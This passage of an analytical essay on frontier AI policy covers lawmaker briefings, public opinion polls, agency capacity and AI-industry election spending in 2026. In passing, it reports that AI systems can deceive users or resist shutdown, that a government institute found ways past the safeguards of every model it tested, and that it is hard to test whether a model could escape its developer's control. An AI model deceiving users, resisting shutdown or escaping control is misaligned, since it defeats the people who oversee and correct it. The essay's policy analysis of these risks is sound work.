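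ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Alex Sobel's bill, has tried to address the problem by meeting lawmakers. It wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory meetings that García Martínez held for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. She spoke to parliamentarians in 126 of them and only to their staff in the other 14. About 42% of the sample sat in the House of Commons, 35% in the House of Lords, and 22% in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures.

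García Martínez reports that many lawmakers had been unfamiliar with the subject a year earlier. They were very surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive users or resist being shut down without an engineer having programmed them to. She also quotes an American advocate who met a member of Congress who did not know that the workings of large language models are hard to interpret, and a district office director who wanted material explaining what a data centre is. These are anecdotes, and she did not test what anyone knew before or after a meeting, but they suggest that some lawmakers had never heard basic facts about AI and that their offices, often with only two to five staff, had no time to look for them.

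By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported ControlAI's statement, which mentions the risk of extinction from AI and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs had warned the group early on that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But ControlAI was reporting on its own campaign, which it has an incentive to present favourably, and the campaign had no comparison group.

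An assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author compares ControlAI's campaign with eight other British ones. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after 16 months and with about three staff working on Parliament. Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign, had gathered 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years. The authors conclude that ControlAI recruited at or near the fastest rate in the group. They are outside ControlAI but not independent of it. They disclose that they belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and that they let ControlAI comment on the draft.

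They also report that about 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. At that rate, the campaign's roughly 160 meetings would have produced fewer than 80 signatures, even if all of them had been first briefings. The other signatures presumably came from people who signed by email or before their meeting began. Politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the message than those who declined, so a briefing might persuade far fewer than half of all parliamentarians.

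The statement was also fairly easy for a Labour MP to support, since it asks the government to keep the party's manifesto promise. Some signatories have gone further by speaking in debates or backing an amendment that would let ministers order AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment. Around 46 MPs, about 7% of the House of Commons, had signed the statement.

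Ministers decide which bills the government introduces. Using government records for late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the figures don't cover what anyone said. Still, the backbenchers ControlAI has persuaded cannot pass a bill without the government's help.

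### What experiments can add

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, in an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023). Each office received one of six messages, chosen at random so that the experiment could show whether information makes a difference. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, while the control group got only background on the think tank. The messages also varied in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics.

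Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the further material or registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information increased engagement by 28% over the control group and stories increased it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic messages did equally well.

These percentages are relative, so the practical effect depends on the control group's engagement rate, which neither the study's abstract nor Schiff and Schiff's article for the London School of Economics gives. If that rate was 3%, about 30 of every 1,000 offices would have engaged with the basic email, 38 with expert information and 40 with a story. If it was 10%, the numbers would be 100, 128 and 134. The lower figures may be closer, since only about 2% of offices answered the survey that Schiff and Schiff sent in December 2021, although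 a survey takes more effort than a click.

A click is good evidence that a subject line or story caught someone's attention, but that person may have been an assistant, and the click doesn't show that the legislator read the material, understood it or changed a vote. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about legislators' judgment. It also took place a year before ChatGPT, when an email about AI had much less competition.

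Offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI engaged more, which suggests that beginners have some interest in learning about it. Offices in more professional legislatures, which have larger staffs and longer sessions, also engaged more. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* explains that lawmakers need time and resources as well as specialised knowledge to write AI policy, so the legislatures that most need help may be the least able to use it.

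The political scientist Adam Zelizer measured legislators' positions rather than clicks in an experiment he described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators four of them, chosen at random. This let him compare some 300 cases where a legislator had been briefed on a bill with about 900 where the legislator had not. Zelizer concludes in *Legislating while Learning* (2018) that information affects legislators' positions. The bills were not about frontier AI, where positions may be harder to change because so much money is at stake.

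Legislators also learn from each other. According to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2024), state legislators with a scientific education are often trusted sources of scientific information for their colleagues. A legislature can therefore act sensibly when only a few members understand a subject, if the others know whom to trust. This makes it less alarming that most members of Congress could not explain how a model works, but relying on a few informed members gives people like Obernolte a great deal of influence.

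### Leaving the details to an agency

Legislators regularly regulate technical subjects without mastering them, which is the best reply to the knowledge argument. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a new medicine worked, and left the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to judge that evidence. Members could decide, without knowing any pharmacology, that companies should prove their claims before selling a drug and that an agency with its own scientists should be able to refuse approval.

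Congress could do the same for frontier AI. Legislators would decide how much risk to accept, which developers to cover and whether an agency could block a release, and the agency would write and update the tests. The EU's AI Act already works partly like this, since it lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for systemic risk without a new law.

Delegating regulation to an agency works only if the agency knows more about the subject than the legislature does. The Federal Aviation Administration had long allowed Boeing employees to do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. Boeing staff misled the agency about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Congress then tightened the agency's oversight of manufacturers. Aviation is still very safe, but an agency that relies on a company to explain its product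 can be misled, just as a legislator can.

Frontier AI is also harder to test than a drug. The FDA can ask for a randomised trial, a method that scientists broadly accept. Nobody has an equivalent test to prove that a model will stay under human control, so experts at an AI agency might disagree. That is a reason to put the tests in rules that officials can revise quickly. It is little reason to leave the decision to developers, because they don't have such a test either.

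In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but it has to do so more explicitly, which requires someone in Congress to know enough to foresee what the agency will need.

### Where governments keep their own experts

Congress gets some of its expertise from fellows, who usually spend about a year in a member's office or with a committee. TechCongress places technologists with members, and the Horizon Fellowship places people in both Congress and federal agencies. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory from 2003 to 2022, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 (Wagstaff 2026, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*). A fellow like her can read a draft bill and tell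 the senator which questions to ask a company.

Fellows have no power to demand a developer's records or test its models, and most leave just as they have learned how Congress works. Outside donors often fund the fellowships. Some critics object to links with the technology industry, and others to funding from donors who worry about AI catastrophe. Kosar thinks the programmes do good on the whole but asks why Congress relies on private money when it could hire such people itself.

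The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main civilian body for testing frontier models. The Biden administration set it up within the Commerce Department as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It started small, with up to $10 million from Congress for 2024. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to their models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary, and the centre has no power of its own to stop a release.

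CAISI needs much less cooperation to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it had run on its own servers. The US government can therefore examine some Chinese models without asking anyone, but it generally needs the developer's consent to examine a closed American model.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more resources. By 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, and Transformer reports that the government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits so it could compete for talent. Its researchers test AI systems themselves. In December 2025 they reported that they had found a way round the safeguards of every system they had tested, though it was taking them longer with newer models.

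But developers decide what the institute can test and when. In April 2024, five months after Sunak announced a testing agreement at Bletchley Park, Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the institute access to their models before release. Access improved later that year, when the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their launch. In 2025, according to TIME, Google let it test Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release. The institute's staff may therefore be unable to tell ministers anything about a model they have the skill to judge, because they have not been able to test it.

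Ministers can be well advised about a risk and still choose not to legislate. When Burnham set out his plans in November 2026 without a frontier AI bill, he had the institute's warning and experts to help him judge the risk. He may have thought the experts were too uncertain to justify a new law, or he may have been more worried about investment and relations with Washington.

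## The case that the public will lead

People who expect the public to bring about rules on frontier AI point out that even well-advised ministers can decide not to act, but in a democracy they have to answer to voters for that decision. A member of Congress needs votes to win an election, but not the support of OpenAI or Google. Companies' campaign spending helps a candidate only by paying for ways to reach voters.

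Public pressure also doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because the promise was its own, and OpenAI has changed its position on licensing, but neither company can withdraw a demand from millions of voters. Voters in both major parties share this demand, so it could survive a change of government. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters that ended on 5 October 2026, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

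### What people say they want

Safety rules get the most support. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults from 24 to 27 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face. The poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. It also found that 91% thought it important to establish "guardrails", but the question about standards is more informative because it mentioned a downside.

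People agree less about who should write the rules. In 2025 Gallup found that 54% of Americans wanted the government to write them and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set, so respondents could evidently choose both. Many people who want AI regulated might therefore be satisfied with something like the White House accord, at least until a company broke it.

Most Americans would also like AI development to slow down. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of AI, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The rest, about a third, weren't sure or didn't answer.

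A full pause divides people more evenly. When Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, 48% chose to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% chose to continue it (The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026)). Support for a pause in the six countries polled ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

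Competition with China gives the public a reason to favor faster AI development, though how strongly people favor it depends on the question. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from the same week, most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and very few wanted to stop development completely. But when Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose between developing AI safely and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead.

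Most of the evidence on public support for banning superintelligence comes from organisations with a position on it. In September 2026, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill that would temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans. The question covered both measures, so the result doesn't show how many would support the permanent ban by itself. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that most did not support developing human-level AI until someone could prove it safe and controllable. A developer could claim to have met that condition.

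Two questions from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours safety rules, show how much the choice of alternatives matters:

| Date and sample | The choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025, 1,228 Americans | Ban the development of more powerful AI, or have no regulation | Ban 48%, no regulation 18% |
| June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Ban more powerful AI, or have mandatory safety and security standards | Ban 21%, standards 66% |

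The first result comes from Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* and the second from AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Support for a ban was less than half as high when people could choose a milder rule. The polls were 17 months apart and sampled different groups, so the comparison is imperfect. But AI hardly became more popular in that time, so the milder option probably explains most of the drop. A campaigner for a ban could accurately quote the first figure, and an opponent could accurately quote the second.

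Swedish political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg used a method that makes this kind of selective quotation harder. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Varying all three at random let the researchers work out how much each affected people's choices.

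Safety mattered most, with people choosing proposals that put it first 12 percentage points more often than those that favoured innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap is much smaller than the majorities in most polls, but it would probably have been wider if every pair of proposals had set safety against innovation.

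American respondents preferred safety and government authority but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, so public opinion seems less likely to produce a treaty between the two countries. The proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results are only indirect evidence of opinion about frontier models.

Low trust in politicians could weaken the demand for rules, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and 39% trusted neither party to handle it well. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 American survey that people who trusted the government more were more likely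 to support regulation, but Lundgren and Tallberg found no such link.

### Petitions and unlikely allies

Campaign groups try to turn the opinions people give when polled into a demand that politicians have to deal with. ControlAI does this mainly by meeting lawmakers, while PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises street protests for an international halt to training the most powerful models.

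The Future of Life Institute published the best-known petition in October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Signing demands little of a famous person, and the petition leaves open who would enforce the prohibition or how. The petition is probably valuable because it shows politicians of either party that they would not be alone in supporting a ban.

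Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon are the clearest example. Sanders, a socialist senator and longtime critic of corporate power, and Bannon, a nationalist who was Trump's chief strategist, have both called for federal action on AI. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the bill that Data for Progress tested, which would halt advanced development until a new federal regulator had set rules. Bannon signed the petition, and in 2025 he campaigned against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Both men distrust the companies, but Bannon's signature does not commit him to supporting a new federal agency, and a coalition like theirs could easily break up over the details of a bill.

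### Why data centres bring out the neighbours

Opposition to data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, has grown much faster than any campaign about superintelligence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply, Annenberg survey finds* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in June and July 2026, up from 49% in a survey that ended in March. By August people had protested in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large sites. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% of respondents said they would oppose a data centre in their community (Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026)). Majorities of both parties were opposed, with 55% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats (WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters,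 poll finds* (2026)).

Olson's argument about small groups helps to explain the difference. Suppose a data centre would cost each of 1,000 nearby households $5,000 through noise, higher bills and a lower house price, and that a $20,000 campaign would make the council 20 percentage points more likely to reject it. The campaign is worth $1,000 to each household, so 40 of them could fund it by paying $500 each, half of what it is worth to them. In the earlier example of a national safety rule, the same 20-point increase was worth $1.60 to each adult.

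A neighbour could still leave the work to the other 39, but people on the same street notice who stays away from the meeting. Neighbours also know where and when to go, because a council or zoning board has to vote on the site at a scheduled meeting. Someone who fears losing control of AI has no such meeting to attend, and she may never find out if she helped prevent a catastrophe.

This opposition is hard to redirect towards frontier safety, though. While opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%. People who used AI often were about as opposed to a local data centre as people who never used it, so most opponents seem to object to the building rather than to AI. A company that loses one site can also look for another, so a local victory may not slow the training of any model.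 A national limit on construction would be harder to avoid, and 56% of voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted limits.

### Fallout and the test ban

Public fear helped produce an agreement on a catastrophic technology in 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The fear had grown since March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died that September. Around 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

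Scientists gave people a more specific reason to fear nuclear tests. The tests released strontium-90, which fell on grass, passed into cows' milk and settled in children's bones. From 1958 a group of scientists and residents in St Louis collected baby teeth to measure it, and their first results, in 1961, showed that levels had risen during the years of testing. The chemist Linus Pauling took a petition from more than 9,000 scientists to the United Nations. Campaign groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and Women Strike for Peace drew attention to the issue in newspapers and on city streets. Parents could ask for an end to the tests that were contaminating milk, even if they could do nothing about nuclear war.

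Public fear doesn't explain the treaty's timing. The three governments had suspended testing in 1958, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 despite protests around the world. Many historians give more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened both leaders, and to their wish to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) connects the treaty to a wider settlement in which West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons. Lawrence Wittner's *Resisting the Bomb* (1997) gives the protesters much more credit. Public pressure is probably why leaders wanted an agreement on testing in particular, while diplomacy determined when they could reach one.

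The public did not get everything it asked for. The negotiators could not agree on inspections to detect underground tests, so the treaty left those tests legal. Fallout declined and the protests shrank. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground.

### Jobs, children and electricity bills

Pressure over AI could end the same way, with rules that deal with what people notice but do not address the risk of catastrophe. In an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). When Annenberg asked about AI's likely effects in 13 areas, people were most negative about privacy, children's safety online and employment. In a September survey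 by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, the most common worry about data centres was the cost of energy, named by 44%, and 16% named AI as a priority for the president and Congress, compared with 60% for the cost of living (Boudreau (2026), *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*).

A politician could respond to public concern about AI with limits on children's chatbots, retraining for workers and a higher electricity tariff for data centres. She could then tell voters that she had dealt with AI. All three policies might be good, but none would involve testing whether a model could escape its developer's control.

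The two kinds of worry overlap, however. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*. About 8 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. In the ABC poll, more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) than of job losses, and hacking is already a reason to test frontier models.

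People who worry about catastrophe also don't need their allies to share their reasons. State attorneys general, state legislators and 17 Republican governors opposed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Many of the moratorium's opponents were concerned about children, fraud or artists' voices. By defeating it, they also kept states free to pass frontier safety laws, and California enacted SB 53 that September. However, they only had to block a measure, which is easier than passing one.

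Some safety provisions could attract the same breadth of support. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 68% of respondents and 64% of Republicans favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. Such a review could check both how a model treats children and whether it helps people make biological weapons. Its effect on safety would depend on what reviewers are required to test. China's security assessment, for example, has a pass mark for political content but none for weapons.

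Legislators may also drop a safety clause while bargaining for votes. Suppose that 45 members of a 100-seat legislature want rules on children's chatbots and need six more votes. Ten members who care mainly about catastrophic risk could supply them in return for mandatory testing of frontier models. But if ten others would vote for the bill in return for a cheap worker retraining scheme, the sponsors can pass it without the testing clause, and most of the voters who asked for action on AI might never notice its absence.

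## Whether public concern changes what politicians do

Politicians respond to public opinion more on some subjects than on others, and the main reason may be how closely voters follow each one. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject, and managers mostly got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government.

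Culpepper argues that politicians gain few votes by mastering a subject that voters are ignoring. They rely instead on people who already understand it, usually company managers, and journalists do the same. Once voters care, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and journalists have a reason to learn the details. Culpepper found this pattern in disputes over executive pay, which many voters resent. Companies can still win such disputes, but their lobbyists and expertise help them less. If he is right, AI companies should have the most influence over technical definitions and the least over issues that voters see on the news.

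*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is more pessimistic about voters' influence. They gathered 1,779 poll questions about proposed policy changes, put to Americans between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes, people in the top tenth by income and organised interest groups. Once they allowed for the views of the wealthy and the interest groups, the views of average citizens made almost no difference. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. On that record, the 86% support for independent safety standards in Quinnipiac's September poll would not guarantee a law.

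The main reply is that average citizens and wealthy ones usually want the same thing. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Average citizens therefore get what they want fairly often. Gilens and Page can answer that average citizens have little power of their own if they win mainly when richer people agree with them.

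Neither side's figures settle whether public concern would change what politicians do about AI. The data exclude issues too obscure for a national poll, where Culpepper would expect business to do best, and they do not distinguish issues that voters barely cared about from those that dominated an election.

### Did Congress follow the public's attention?

Research on AI suggests that politicians notice when the public talks about AI, but may not notice what worries people about it. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024) collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles. He used keyword lists to identify messages about innovation, competition with other countries, and ethics, a category that covered bias, transparency, human rights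 and safety.

Interest in AI was growing in those years, and two rising trends can look related even if neither affects the other, so Schiff used statistical models that allow for trends. In a week when the public posted unusually often about AI (one standard deviation above normal), members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages on AI than their baseline of 6.7, an increase of 22%. When Congress posted unusually often, public messages rose by only about 2%. A second model, which used each group's messages from the previous two weeks to predict what the others would post, also suggested that the public was leading.

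The pattern did not hold for ethics. When more of the public's messages concerned innovation, Congress posted 20% more about innovation. For ethics the increase was 13%, and Schiff could not rule out chance. Yet the share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Congress's interest in ethics evidently came from elsewhere, perhaps academics, campaigners or the press.

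The difference between 20% and 13% is small enough that chance could also explain it, so the study is weak evidence that Congress ignores the public's ethical worries. People who posted with #AI before ChatGPT existed were also unrepresentative of voters, and probably included a larger share of enthusiasts and professionals. Politicians can post on Twitter without committing to any action. Schiff measured only whether the public could put AI on the agenda, which is the first stage of policy-making, and warned that outside events could have influenced both the public's posts and the politicians'.

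### Two networks of donors

The US elections of 3 November 2026 were a harder test, because politicians could lose their jobs. Two networks of political groups, both with money from the AI industry, spent heavily on opposite sides.

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that summarises The Intercept's analysis of election filings. Fairshake raised a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry, and supported friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future has a main super PAC, one affiliate for Democrats (Think Big) and another for Republicans (American Mission). Build American AI, the group behind the $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal rule, is its nonprofit arm and does not have to name its donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife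 Anna gave the network $25 million, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025.

The network's strategists said in a Leading the Future press release (2025) that it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework for AI". Reporters at the news site NOTUS took this to mean stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First a few months later to oppose it. Public First wants transparency rules for frontier developers and export controls on advanced chips, and opposes preemption of state laws. It also has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and separate super PACs for each party. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money. Public First Action has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest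 groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic must therefore have given more after its $20 million in February. The Intercept reported that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it was spent on elections. That condition has limited effect, because the gift can free other donors' money for campaigning.

News reports give very different sums for the two networks, mostly because they count different things:

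| Network | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Money that donors had committed, as the group announced |
| Leading the Future | $125 million | Money the whole network raised in 2025, by its own account |
| Leading the Future | $50.3 million | Money the main committee raised, in its federal filing |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | Spending on the midterms |
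| Leading the Future | $27.4 million | Spending on primaries |
| Leading the Future | $7.4 million | Direct spending on general-election races by late October |
| Public First | More than $63 million | Spending on the midterms, by its own account |
| Public First | $1.1 million | Direct spending on general-election races by 26 October |

The midterm spending totals come from a syndicated report in NDTV Profit, and the figure for spending on primaries comes from UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The Intercept put the two networks' combined spending on primaries at $50.7 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First if both counts used the same definitions.

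Public First, which is critical of the industry, outspent Leading the Future, which defends it, by $63 million to $54 million on the broad totals. But Leading the Future spent more directly on candidates up to late October, about $35 million to $24 million. Late spending, state races, staff and advertisements that discuss an issue without asking for a vote could help explain why the two measures differ.

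### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had written the RAISE Act, the state's frontier safety law, and was running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. The network first advertised in the district in December 2025, six months before the Democratic primary. According to filings, it spent about $8.2 million against him and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him, though NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending at $15 million.

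Bores lost on 23 June to his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39.1% with 85% of the vote counted. Leading the Future could claim a victory, but Bores might well have lost without its attacks. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Many observers thought the attacks had even helped Bores, because they let him run as an opponent of the AI industry.

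The network cared less about the result in one district than about its effect on politicians elsewhere. A legislator who saw Bores lose might avoid the subject, and nobody would know if she had dropped a bill as a result. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers out of taking risks on AI safety, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

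Some of the visible effects were the opposite. The race mobilised people who favour AI safety rules, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said in October that he would not give again. The two networks had also largely stopped backing candidates directly by the general election. The Intercept found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and attributed the change to public hostility towards data centres and AI.

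### Why 41 out of 48 proves little

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 (85%) won, with two races still uncalled. Of Public First's 17 candidates, 10 (59%) won. The opponents of regulation therefore appear to have done much better in the election.

But the rates depend mostly on whom each network chose to support. Suppose that a candidate in a safe seat has a 95% chance of winning and a candidate in a close race has a 40% chance, and that neither network's money has any effect:

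- If Leading the Future backs 40 candidates in safe seats and 8 in close races, it can expect 38 + 3.2, or about 41 winners.
- If Public First backs 6 candidates in safe seats and 11 in close races, it can expect 5.7 + 4.4, or about 10 winners.

Both networks could have had the same results without changing any votes. A network could also have a lot of influence despite a low success rate. If it backed ten outsiders and raised each one's chance of winning from 10% to 40%, its candidates would lose six of the ten races on average, but win three more than they would have without its support.

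The split between safe and close races in this example is invented, but Leading the Future did favour likely winners. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that it mostly supported candidates in safe seats in the general election. In May it was backing the front-runners for Senate seats in Louisiana and Oklahoma, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026). Most of its candidates in competitive races lost. Among those candidates, it spent the most on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a Republican in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Reports of the sum range from over $2 million, which covers only American Mission, to $4.8 million, which includes Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to the network.

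Campaign spending in a safe seat can still buy influence, because the real contest is the primary, where voters know less about the candidates and a few advertisements have more effect. Leading the Future also paid to support Jay Obernolte in his June primary. He already sponsored the main federal bill and advocated overriding state laws, so the network had no need to change his mind and wanted to keep him in Congress. The figure of 41 out of 48 counts only candidates the network supported, so it leaves out Bores, the network's best-known success.

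A better measure is what the winners do after the election, and some of the candidates Leading the Future backed have already disappointed it. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 of support, stressed innovation and competitiveness, as the network would have hoped. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws. They were committed to regulation before Public First spent anything on them, so their votes in Congress will be poor evidence that its spending changes politicians' positions.

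### What voters told the exit polls

In an April survey of senior congressional staff, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), only 6% named AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. In NBC's November exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress, and two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good.

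Salience almost certainly rose over the year, but by much less than the jump from 6% to 56% suggests. The staff were guessing what voters would think and could name only three issues, while voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues major. When polls made people rank their concerns, AI still came well below the cost of living. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that the economy was far ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey on the eve of the election, and respondents to a Marquette poll in Wisconsin ranked data centres below living costs, immigration and the economy. AP-NORC's question on AI's effect on the environment gives clearer evidence of change. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reported that the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned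 rose from 41% to 53% in a year.

News organisations disagree about what the exit poll measured. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* applies the 56% to "AI and data centers". Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* describes the question as about data centres alone, and splits the same total into 23% who called the issue crucial and 33% who called it major. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that "AI data centers" were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial one. American networks have usually shared a single exit poll, so CBS may be reporting the same result rather than independently confirming it.

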